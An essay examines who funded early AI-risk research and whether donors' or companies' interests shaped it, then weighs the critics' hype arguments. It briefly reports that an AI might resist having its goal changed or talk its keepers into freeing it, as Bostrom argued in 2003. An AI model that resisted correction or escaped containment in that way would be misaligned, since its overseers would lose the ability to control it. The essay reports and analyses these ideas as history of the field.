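Musk put $5 million into DeepMind after Hassabis warned him about AI over lunch in 2012. In a June 2014 CNBC interview, he mentioned that investment and a newer one in Vicarious, and said he wanted to keep an eye on AI, not to earn a return. This fits his behaviour fairly well, since he tried to stop DeepMind's sale to Google, which would turn his shares into cash.

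The sale of DeepMind ended Musk's stake in it a year before he gave money to FLI. In January 2015 he still had an interest in Vicarious, whose two founders had just been in San Juan with him, and he ran Tesla, which was developing self-driving features for its cars. He therefore had a financial interest in AI when he made the gift. He also helped launch OpenAI that December, a few months after most of the funded projects began, but OpenAI had no shares that could gain value.

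The research funded by the grants was unlikely to make Elon Musk richer. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, listed projects on how machines might learn people's preferences, how to keep weapons under "meaningful human control", and how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, won a grant to study how a learning system could detect situations its designers had not anticipated. A maker of self-driving cars could use such a method, but so could its competitors, because academics publish their results.

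Musk had some power to steer the work through the terms of his gift. CSER (2015), which he advised, announced on 15 January that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. FLI ran the competition and opened applications on 22 January (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*). It offered $6 million and asked for first proposals of 300 to 1,000 words by 1 March (call reproduced in *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*). Almost 300 teams applied. After what Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, described as a "grueling expert review", FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July. It kept the other $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas later looked most promising.

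No account of the competition describes Musk choosing winners. The most detailed account comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that added $1,186,000 and sent representatives to the final panel meeting in late June. It judged that the panel had consistently recommended proposals for their quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. As a co-funder, Open Philanthropy had some interest in the competition's success, but it also published several complaints about how FLI ran it, which makes its praise more credible.

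One of Musk's conditions did affect the choice of projects. FLI had to spend his $6 million evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, while applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support. A one-year grant of $100,000 would use up that much of the first year's allowance and also leave FLI with $100,000 less to spend on longer projects in each of the next two years. FLI could therefore spend the full sum only if nearly every project lasted three years. Open Philanthropy's money made room for shorter projects, and many of the teams it asked to spread their work over a longer period agreed.

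Budget advice from FLI may have had a larger effect. It told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants told Open Philanthropy that such small grants hardly justified the effort of applying. Several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy never learned why, but suspected that the budgets were part of the reason, and that this helped explain why few winners worked on deep learning. If so, the budget advice, rather than anyone's shareholdings, helped steer the first large grant programme on AI safety away from the systems that companies were building.

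The academics had the closest conflicts of interest. According to Sandberg, FHI researchers received $1.8 million, which is about a quarter of the total. Daniel Dewey of FHI had helped draft the research priorities that FLI published with its call for proposals, and Open Philanthropy describes him as "highly involved" in helping FLI run the competition. Stuart Russell, who also helped draft the priorities, led a winning project. So did Francesca Rossi, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference and joined FLI's advisory board that January. Some overlap was probably unavoidable because so few people worked on the subject, but FLI did not explain in its announcement of the winners how it handled applications from its own associates.

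### Open Philanthropy's interests

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, as the article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* explains. Moskovitz had also invested in Vicarious, so the couple had a stake in two companies developing AI. The couple's staff had more say over the FLI grants than Musk did. At the final meeting, Open Philanthropy focused on the proposals whose success depended on how much it gave.

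Dario Amodei, who worked at the Chinese internet company Baidu at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, was the charity's technical adviser on the first round. He and the charity's staff concluded that academic work on AI risk deserved more money, because $6 million would leave too many good proposals unfunded.

Open Philanthropy listed "counterproductive regulation" as a risk of its grant, because attention to AI safety might provoke it, but expected this kind of research to make bad rules less likely on balance. Facebook would presumably have welcomed that, but many people with no financial interest in the company also dislike badly designed rules, and the grants Open Philanthropy helped to fund included one for a new Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI policy.

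### Peter Thiel's gifts and his investment

Peter Thiel supported the Singularity Institute for years before DeepMind existed. The institute, which changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, later publicly listed his foundation among its top donors, with about $1.6 million in contributions. He also funded its Singularity Summits, including the 2010 summit, where Hassabis went to find him.

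Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors in DeepMind earned a 5,000% return when Google bought it. Taken literally, that return would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into 51 times as much, about £71 million, or $118 million at the exchange rate of the time. At a price of $600 million, the 27% held by his firm, Founders Fund, would have been worth $162 million. The two figures are compatible if the firm bought more shares in later rounds at higher prices. By either figure, the investment brought in many times what Thiel gave the institute.

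Thiel's first gifts to the institute cannot have served an interest in DeepMind. Later ones could have, but it is hard to see how, because DeepMind's price depended on its researchers and its game-playing program, not on essays from a small non-profit in California. Thiel does not seem to have steered those essays either, since he wanted the singularity to arrive sooner, while Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, was warning that it could kill everyone.

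The institute also came to depend on him less. In its *January 2015 Newsletter*, MIRI thanked more than 80 donors who had helped it raise $200,000 that winter.

Thiel profited in a way that none of the three questions covers. He met Hassabis through the conference he paid for, so he made money from the institute's contacts, whatever its researchers concluded. An investor might fund such meetings for that reason alone, but there is no evidence that Thiel planned it.

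### Eric Horvitz and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) grew out of the AAAI panel. Horvitz thought many of the panel's questions were too large for a single study, and proposed a programme at Stanford that would return to them every five years for at least a century. He first approached the university in early 2014 (2013, according to The New York Times). Stanford accepted the proposal in June 2014, and the project launched that December.

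Horvitz and his wife, Mary, paid for the study themselves. Future Timeline (2014), reprinting Stanford's announcement, names the couple as the donors, and GeekWire confirmed this when the study's second report appeared. None of the announcements gives the sum, though Horvitz said it was enough to fund the study for a century and might grow. His later slides describe an endowment that will last as long as Stanford does. A permanent endowment gives donors less leverage than annual grants because they cannot threaten to withhold next year's money.

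At the time, Horvitz was managing director of Microsoft Research's main laboratory. He gave his own money, but Microsoft paid his salary, and a senior manager at such a company would normally hold shares as well. He also sat on the standing committee that runs the study. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) first named him as the committee's leader, but a correction named Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, instead. Four of the seven members, including Horvitz and Grosz, had served on the AAAI panel.

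This committee had real power over the first report. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, explain that it chose the theme, wrote the charge and recruited Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin to chair the study panel. It then picked the other sixteen panelists with him. The committee had expected several years for this work but hurried because AI was moving into daily life quickly, and Grosz and Stone admit that the panel was less diverse in field and geography than they wanted.

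Three of the seventeen panelists worked for companies: Astro Teller at Google's research division X, Rodney Brooks at Rethink Robotics, and Ece Kamar at Microsoft. Kamar had written papers with Horvitz. Oren Etzioni ran a non-profit institute founded by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. The other thirteen were at universities. Five of the seventeen, including Stone and Etzioni, had also sat on the AAAI panel.

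MIRI counted two of the eighteen topics in Horvitz's framing memo as part of its own subject, the control of superintelligence, and noted that nobody had said when they would be studied. The first panel did not study them. The committee had asked it to consider a typical North American city over the next fifteen years, which left little room for long-term AI risk. The panel's report, published in September 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". Stone told the New York Times, in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, that leaving out the singularity "was a conscious decision not to give credence to this in the report".

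The report matched its donor's opinion. When the study began, Horvitz was unconvinced by warnings that superintelligent machines would escape human control, according to the Times article quoted in *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!*. The report's position on regulation also suited his employer, Microsoft. The panel considered attempts to regulate AI in general "misguided" because AI isn't one thing and its risks vary by field. That same week, *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* reported that Microsoft and four other companies planned an industry body to police themselves, partly out of concern about outside rules, and that Horvitz was one of the executives involved.

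The case for influence is stronger for this gift than for any other in the table, but some of the panel's other recommendations weaken it. Grosz and Stone note that the panel wanted AI systems to be open to reverse engineering, which software companies usually resist, so that independent academics, government experts and journalists could check them for fairness, privacy and security. The panel also asked for more AI expertise in government. Its doubts about superintelligence were common among AI professors, as they had been in 2009. Two years after the report, Grosz and Stone still called general-purpose AI "science fiction". Horvitz may have influenced the result mostly by helping to choose a committee and panel from a profession that already agreed with him.

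The committee's membership rotates, so later panels could take a different direction. AI100 is preparing its 2026 report under Sheila McIlraith, a Toronto computer scientist who also served on the AAAI panel.

### What studies of funding have measured

The strongest evidence that funding changes findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pooled earlier comparisons of drug and device studies. Manufacturer-sponsored studies reached favourable overall conclusions about 34% more often than other studies. The measure is fairly clear because "favourable" plainly means that the sponsor's product works.

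Research on AI has mostly counted industry ties. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined the CVs of 135 computer scientists working on AI at four leading North American universities and could establish the funding of 83. Of these, 48 (58%) had received money from a large technology company. Among 33 who had worked on AI ethics, 32 had some financial tie, counting past jobs and internships. An AI ethics panel without industry ties would therefore be hard to find, but these figures don't measure whether people with ties wrote anything different. Neither does Bosten and Kleinberg's 2025 count of company affiliations in language research.

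The 2026 study of social media research by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues also compared what people worked on. Authors with industry ties tended not to study the effects of platform-wide features, the part of the business that companies control most directly. Their papers also attracted more attention from other academics, journalists and policymakers. The companies may have changed these authors' interests, or they may have favored researchers who already had such interests, which is known as industrial selection. The effect on the field is similar either way.

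### How far the findings apply to personal gifts

All of these studies looked at companies, and none measured gifts from individuals. Early AI risk research also had too few donors for statistical analysis, so applying the studies' findings to those donors relies on analogy.

The medical result is the least relevant because it depends on a study testing a product its sponsor sells, and nobody who funded FHI or CSER was selling a product that researchers there tested. It is also unclear which conclusion would favour an AI company. Horvitz's study reassured the public, while much of the work Musk paid for started from the possibility that AI could escape control. Both men had a stake in companies developing AI, so their stakes do not explain this difference. Their opinions explain it, since each had expressed his view before he gave the money and gave it to people who broadly shared that view,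 a pattern Thiel does not fit.

The finding about selection therefore carries over best from company funding to individual donors. An individual may even choose what to fund more freely than a company, because there is no board to persuade. AI risk was such a small field in 2012 that one donor could create a research post, as Tamas did at FHI, or fund most of a centre's activities, as Tallinn did at Cambridge. In the same years, a technology company funded only a small part of computer scientists' work.

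Dependence on a donor can also affect what recipients tell the donor, even when no company is involved. While Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to add to Musk's money, FLI gave it an estimate of how many first-round proposals were strong. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. It pointed out that FLI was both asking it for money and advising it on how to spend that money, though it did not accuse FLI of dishonesty. A university laboratory hoping to renew a grant from Google would face the same temptation.

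Readers are less likely to notice a funder's financial interest in AI companies when the money is a personal gift than when it comes from a company. Disclosure forms cover researchers' funders and the researchers' own shares, but not the shares their funders hold. A researcher with an FLI grant in 2015 could name Musk as the source of the money and complete the form correctly, and readers still wouldn't learn from it that Musk had invested in Vicarious.

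## What critics and defenders infer from the ties

People who make the hype argument agree that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies, but they disagree about what the companies gain. Most are talking about company executives since 2023, and few mention the academics of 2008 to 2015.

One explanation for the warnings is that they help sell AI. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, said the warnings need not scare customers away because customers are paying for the "fearsome power" they describe. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives an example from the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described the model's testing and failures. OpenAI told a frightening story about the model's behaviour but left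 out the prompts and help that people had given it, and well-known writers repeated the story.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and had sat on the AAAI panel, thinks the companies want regulation. In October 2023 he told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. He called the fear "a weapon for lobbyists" (Business Insider, *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears*, 2023). A volunteer project may not be able to afford a licence to develop AI, while a large firm easily can. Musk replied that the danger came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, not from "some startup in a garage" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Rules that applied only to such clusters would burden the large companies but not their small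 competitors, so Ng's argument depends on which rules the companies seek.

Other critics say the warnings draw attention away from present harms. The linguist Emily Bender made this case to the BBC in 2026, giving environmental damage and the exploitation of workers as examples. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reproduced her remarks. Kayser-Bril dates the strategy to spring 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. He doubts that executives agreed on it at a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that talk of extinction worked.

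All of these critics could accept that academics raised the alarm first and meant it, since people who profit from concern about a risk can exaggerate it without having invented it.

### Gebru and Torres on ideas that led to companies

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres discuss the earlier period. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, whose supporters hope to overcome human limits through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. Torres once belonged to the longtermist community.

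Gebru said at a public event in July 2023, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that DeepMind's founders, especially Legg, belonged to these movements, and that Musk and Thiel funded the company. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then raised the prospect of both utopia and apocalypse. When Google bought DeepMind, people in the same circles became alarmed and founded OpenAI, and some of them later left to found Anthropic. Gebru called the utopia and the apocalypse "two sides of the same coin" because both lead the same people to build AGI.

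On this account, belief in AGI led to the companies, whereas in the hype argument, companies promote the belief. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. Gebru and Torres therefore agree with the defenders that the ideas came first, but they don't find this reassuring because they think the ideas set off the race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise traces Altman's decision to found OpenAI to the writings that now alarm activists.

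Gebru and Torres developed the argument in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, using the movements' own writings, investigative reporting on money and a history of eugenics, to which they trace transhumanism. According to Jaiswal (2025), they name Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz among the movements' rich supporters. They also argue that companies call the pursuit of AGI a safety project to avoid answering for the harm they already cause.

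The account fits several people well. Legg, Tallinn and Musk all worried about AI before they founded or invested in a company that was building it. It explains less well why people in the same movements wanted different things. Thiel funded Yudkowsky's institute, but he wanted to hasten the singularity that Yudkowsky feared. Because the label covers both men, it doesn't help predict what a researcher funded by Thiel would write. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all.

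### Who gained from alarm

Applied to the academics of 2008 to 2015, the hype argument needs three premises:

1. The researchers who warned about AI had ties to companies.
2. The ties gave someone a stake in alarm.
3. That stake changed what the researchers said.

The evidence for ties is good but uneven. Tallinn was a director of DeepMind while helping to found CSER, and five company employees helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. Bostrom and Price, who did much of the writing and speaking at Oxford and Cambridge, had no known shares in, or salary from, an AI company.

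AI companies differed in whether they stood to benefit from alarm about AI. Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind after Hassabis warned him about superintelligence, so a warning could help a young company that needed investors. Facebook saw alarm as a threat. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, where he and some of Facebook's AI researchers tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world by moving into AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely retells this story, from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in The Obsolete Newsletter.

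Lovely's December 2024 essay is the most detailed reply to the hype argument. He collected statements about extinction by the heads of the largest technology companies and found that Musk was the only one then in office who had explicitly said AI might cause it. Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. Lovely argues that more of them would have raised the alarm if doing so were good for business.

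This is strong evidence about giant firms, but a critic could answer that they already had customers and money, while OpenAI and DeepMind had to attract both. Sam Altman is the critic's best example. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a September 2024 essay on the future of AI, when his company was close to the centre of the industry, he did not mention extinction. Lovely thinks Altman believed what he wrote in 2015 and later came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. One of Lovely's readers objected that the same record would also fit someone who talked about the danger to win support and stopped once safety became less profitable. Altman's statements alone are not enough to show which of them is right.

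Academics had few obvious rewards for warning about superintelligence. A philosopher who did so in 2010 could hope for money from a few rich donors but risked looking foolish to most AI professors. Torres remembers how hard it was, years before 2023, to interest leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in the subject. Gebru remembers that many people in the field laughed at Musk's warnings. Both are critics of the movement, so they had no reason to make its early members look brave.

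Alarm about AI may not be good publicity now. According to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026), Ng in April 2026 cited a large British study of which messages turn people against AI, in which the claim that AI will cause extinction failed to persuade. This weakens the idea that companies frighten people in order to impress them, but it doesn't contradict what Ng said in 2023, because a lobbyist has to convince a few legislators, not the public.

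### What the texts said before the ties

The academics' main claims look much the same in later texts as in those written before any AI company could have influenced them, which suggests that company interests did not change what they said.

In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good (1962) thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He assumed that governments would be involved and considered what might happen if America built the first two.

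Good's (1966) paper on the intelligence explosion, usually dated to 1965, is most often quoted for the claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* points out that writers who quote it nearly always leave out the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and the paper's first sentence, which claims that human survival depends on "the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good held research posts at the time at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, neither of which was a company.

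Bostrom set out his early view most clearly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2003, two years before Martin's money reached Oxford. He argued that a superintelligence could have any goal, including making paperclips, and would resist attempts to change it. A machine built to make paperclips has a reason to keep that goal if it expects a new one to lead to fewer paperclips. He also thought a machine on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might talk its keepers into letting it out.

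Russell, Dewey and Tegmark covered both problems in their 2015 paper on research priorities. Hassabis and Horvitz commented on that paper, but they can't have been the source of ideas that Bostrom had published in 2003.

| Text | What could go wrong | What the writers wanted | Known link to a company building AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Several machines come into conflict | One machine, under the United Nations | None |
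| Good, 1965 | The machine is not docile | Early construction | None |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Its makers give it a harmful goal by mistake, or keep it for themselves | Construction with great care, as soon as possible | None |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, about 2011 | Machines harm people, or use superior intelligence for ill | Ways to make AI safe as it nears and passes human ability | Thiel, a DeepMind investor, funded Yudkowsky's institute |
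| Research priorities, 2015 | A system resists correction | Research on control | Company staff commented on a draft |

The fourth row refers to a handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky also discussed the nearer future and whether machines could deserve moral consideration. Hassabis had spoken at an FHI conference by then, but the chapter's concern with safety continues that of the 2003 paper. If Bostrom's emphasis changed, it moved towards the difficulty of control, the title of his lectures in late 2011. He had been keener to hurry in 2003, before he had met anyone from DeepMind.

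The third premise therefore fails for the central claims about danger. Company interests could still have affected what researchers recommended or left out.

### Steering towards "build it safely"

A stronger version of the criticism accepts that the worry came first, but holds that ties to industry and technology fortunes steered it towards "build it safely" and away from "do not build it". Gebru and Torres come close to this in the abstract of their paper, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, where they write that researchers work on "safe AGI" without seriously questioning whether anyone can or should build it. At the 2023 event, Gebru described the movement as a secular religion that suits billionaires because it asks them to save humanity rather than give up their wealth or treat their workers better.

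In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) also cites a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. They found that the existential risk field often favours speeding up protective technologies, such as AI that shares human values, but dismisses giving up or stopping a dangerous technology as infeasible. Their criticism carries some weight because both worked in the field.

The preference for building is older than the ties, however. Good already had it in 1965, and Bostrom gave an argument for it in 2003:

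1. If superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to face its risks whatever they do.
2. Once it exists, it could help with other existential risks, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.
3. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive that danger and then superintelligence as well.
4. It is therefore safest to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

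If the chance of a nanotechnology disaster is *n* and the chance of an AI disaster is *s*, the chance of surviving both is (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*) when nanotechnology comes first. That chance rises to 1 − *s* when superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology. With made-up values of 10% for *n* and 30% for *s*, humanity's chance of survival is 63% in the first case and 70% in the second.

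The weak point is that *s* may change. If waiting gives researchers time to cut the AI risk from 30% to 20%, the chance of surviving both dangers rises to 72%, and waiting becomes the better choice. "With great care" and "as soon as possible" can conflict, and Bostrom did not say in 2003 how to choose between them. The argument also assumes that people can do little to stop AI permanently, an assumption that Cremer and Kemp criticised.

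Bostrom wanted superintelligence because he hoped it would end disease and poverty, stop ageing and let people copy their minds into computers. These reasons had nothing to do with a company's profits. Torres says that Bostrom took part in an early transhumanist movement in the 1990s. Transhumanism is therefore a better explanation than money for why he favored building superintelligence, and Gebru and Torres would presumably agree.

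The case for steering would be much stronger if historians found a draft whose proposed limits on AI companies were removed after a donor or company employee had read it. A gift with conditions attached would also strengthen it, as would evidence that researchers who argued against building AGI were denied funding while others with similar records received it. No such evidence has come to light for 2008 to 2015. The Puerto Rico priorities contain no limits on companies, but nobody has published an earlier draft that did.

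There is some evidence against steering. Some researchers without ties were just as unwilling to say "do not build it", and some funded researchers did say it and kept their funding. Good and the early Bostrom had no ties and wanted to build. Yudkowsky's institute took money from Thiel and Tallinn, and he later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. FLI, which Musk had funded in 2015, called in March 2023 for an immediate halt to AI development, as New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* reported. Gebru discounts this example because Musk signed FLI's letter and then announced his own AI company. She thinks he predicts an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading laboratory. That is a fair doubt about Musk, but FLI still asked for something that most AI companies did not want.

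Both examples come from 2023 or later, when AGI seemed much closer. They show that money from technology fortunes did not permanently prevent these people from opposing AGI, but they don't show what the same people would have said in 2012 with different donors. The earlier silence also has an innocent explanation, because DeepMind's best program in 2014 played Atari games, and few people campaign to ban a technology that nobody knows how to build.

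It is harder to rule out that donors steered the field by choosing whom to fund. A donor who wanted safe AGI did not have to change Bostrom's mind, because Bostrom already wanted it. Such a donor could pay for another researcher who agreed, as Tamas did at FHI, while someone who wanted to stop AGI altogether might never hear of a suitable job. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how this can happen without anyone giving orders. Its hypothetical example is a student whose worry, sincere at every stage, leads them to join a university group, read *Superintelligence*, take career advice from an online community and end up building language models at a technology company.

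Ahmed and colleagues mostly describe the field as it was after 2020, when it had career advisers, forecasting projects and prize competitions. FHI and CSER had almost none of this in 2012. Selection probably affected who joined the field as it grew. But it can't explain why the field's founders wanted to build AGI safely, because they wanted that before they had jobs to offer.

### What an early date can prove

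Defenders such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Grace argue that the worry cannot have begun as company marketing, because Turing, Good and, in his early work, Bostrom raised it before OpenAI and DeepMind existed. This refutes the claim that either company invented the danger, but few critics make that claim.

The idea's age also doesn't explain why it later won money and attention. By Kayser-Bril's account, American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023, when the idea was more than seventy years old, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning of extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May.

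A defender would say that AI had become much more capable, which is how Selman explained the change in opinion between 2009 and 2015. Kayser-Bril credits executives. Ahmed and colleagues point to money, including large 2022 grants from a fund linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. ChatGPT, the grants and the executives' statement all came within about a year, so it is hard to separate their effects by timing. They probably reinforced one another, since a warning from the head of a company is more persuasive when the company's product has just surprised people.

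Much of the early discussion also escaped expert review, even when it was independent of companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community, and may have given up some of the strengths of universities by doing so. They often wrote on blogs or at a small non-profit, where no journal editor or rival professor had to approve their work.

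The sincerity of insiders' warnings is easier to defend than their originality. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that people inside the companies regard the danger as real and work with models weeks before the public sees them. They may therefore be warning about things that outsiders can't yet check. But many versions of the hype argument require only that insiders work for a company that benefits from their warnings, which can be true even if the insiders are sincere.

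These ties do not show whether the warnings are true. New Lines Magazine traced the fears of Musk and other rich men to Yudkowsky's online community, but added that this origin does not make the ideas wrong. Lovely similarly argues that a conflict of interest alone does not discredit a claim. The same applies to critics such as Ng, who helped found a research team at Google and once taught Altman. Those ties alone do not discredit his argument about open source. A claim is also not right just because someone made it early, since people can be wrong for decades without a financial motive.

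Grba also criticises the content of Bostrom's work, and those objections don't depend on who funded FHI. He writes that there is no reason to expect a program with a fixed goal to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This misses Bostrom's argument, in which the machine's only goal is to make paperclips and it resists people because they might stop it. Grba has a stronger objection when he complains that Bostrom takes the possibility of superintelligence for granted. In 2003 Bostrom claimed only that nobody had good grounds for calling the chance of superintelligence within the lifetime of people then alive negligible, and he gave little evidence for a higher probability.
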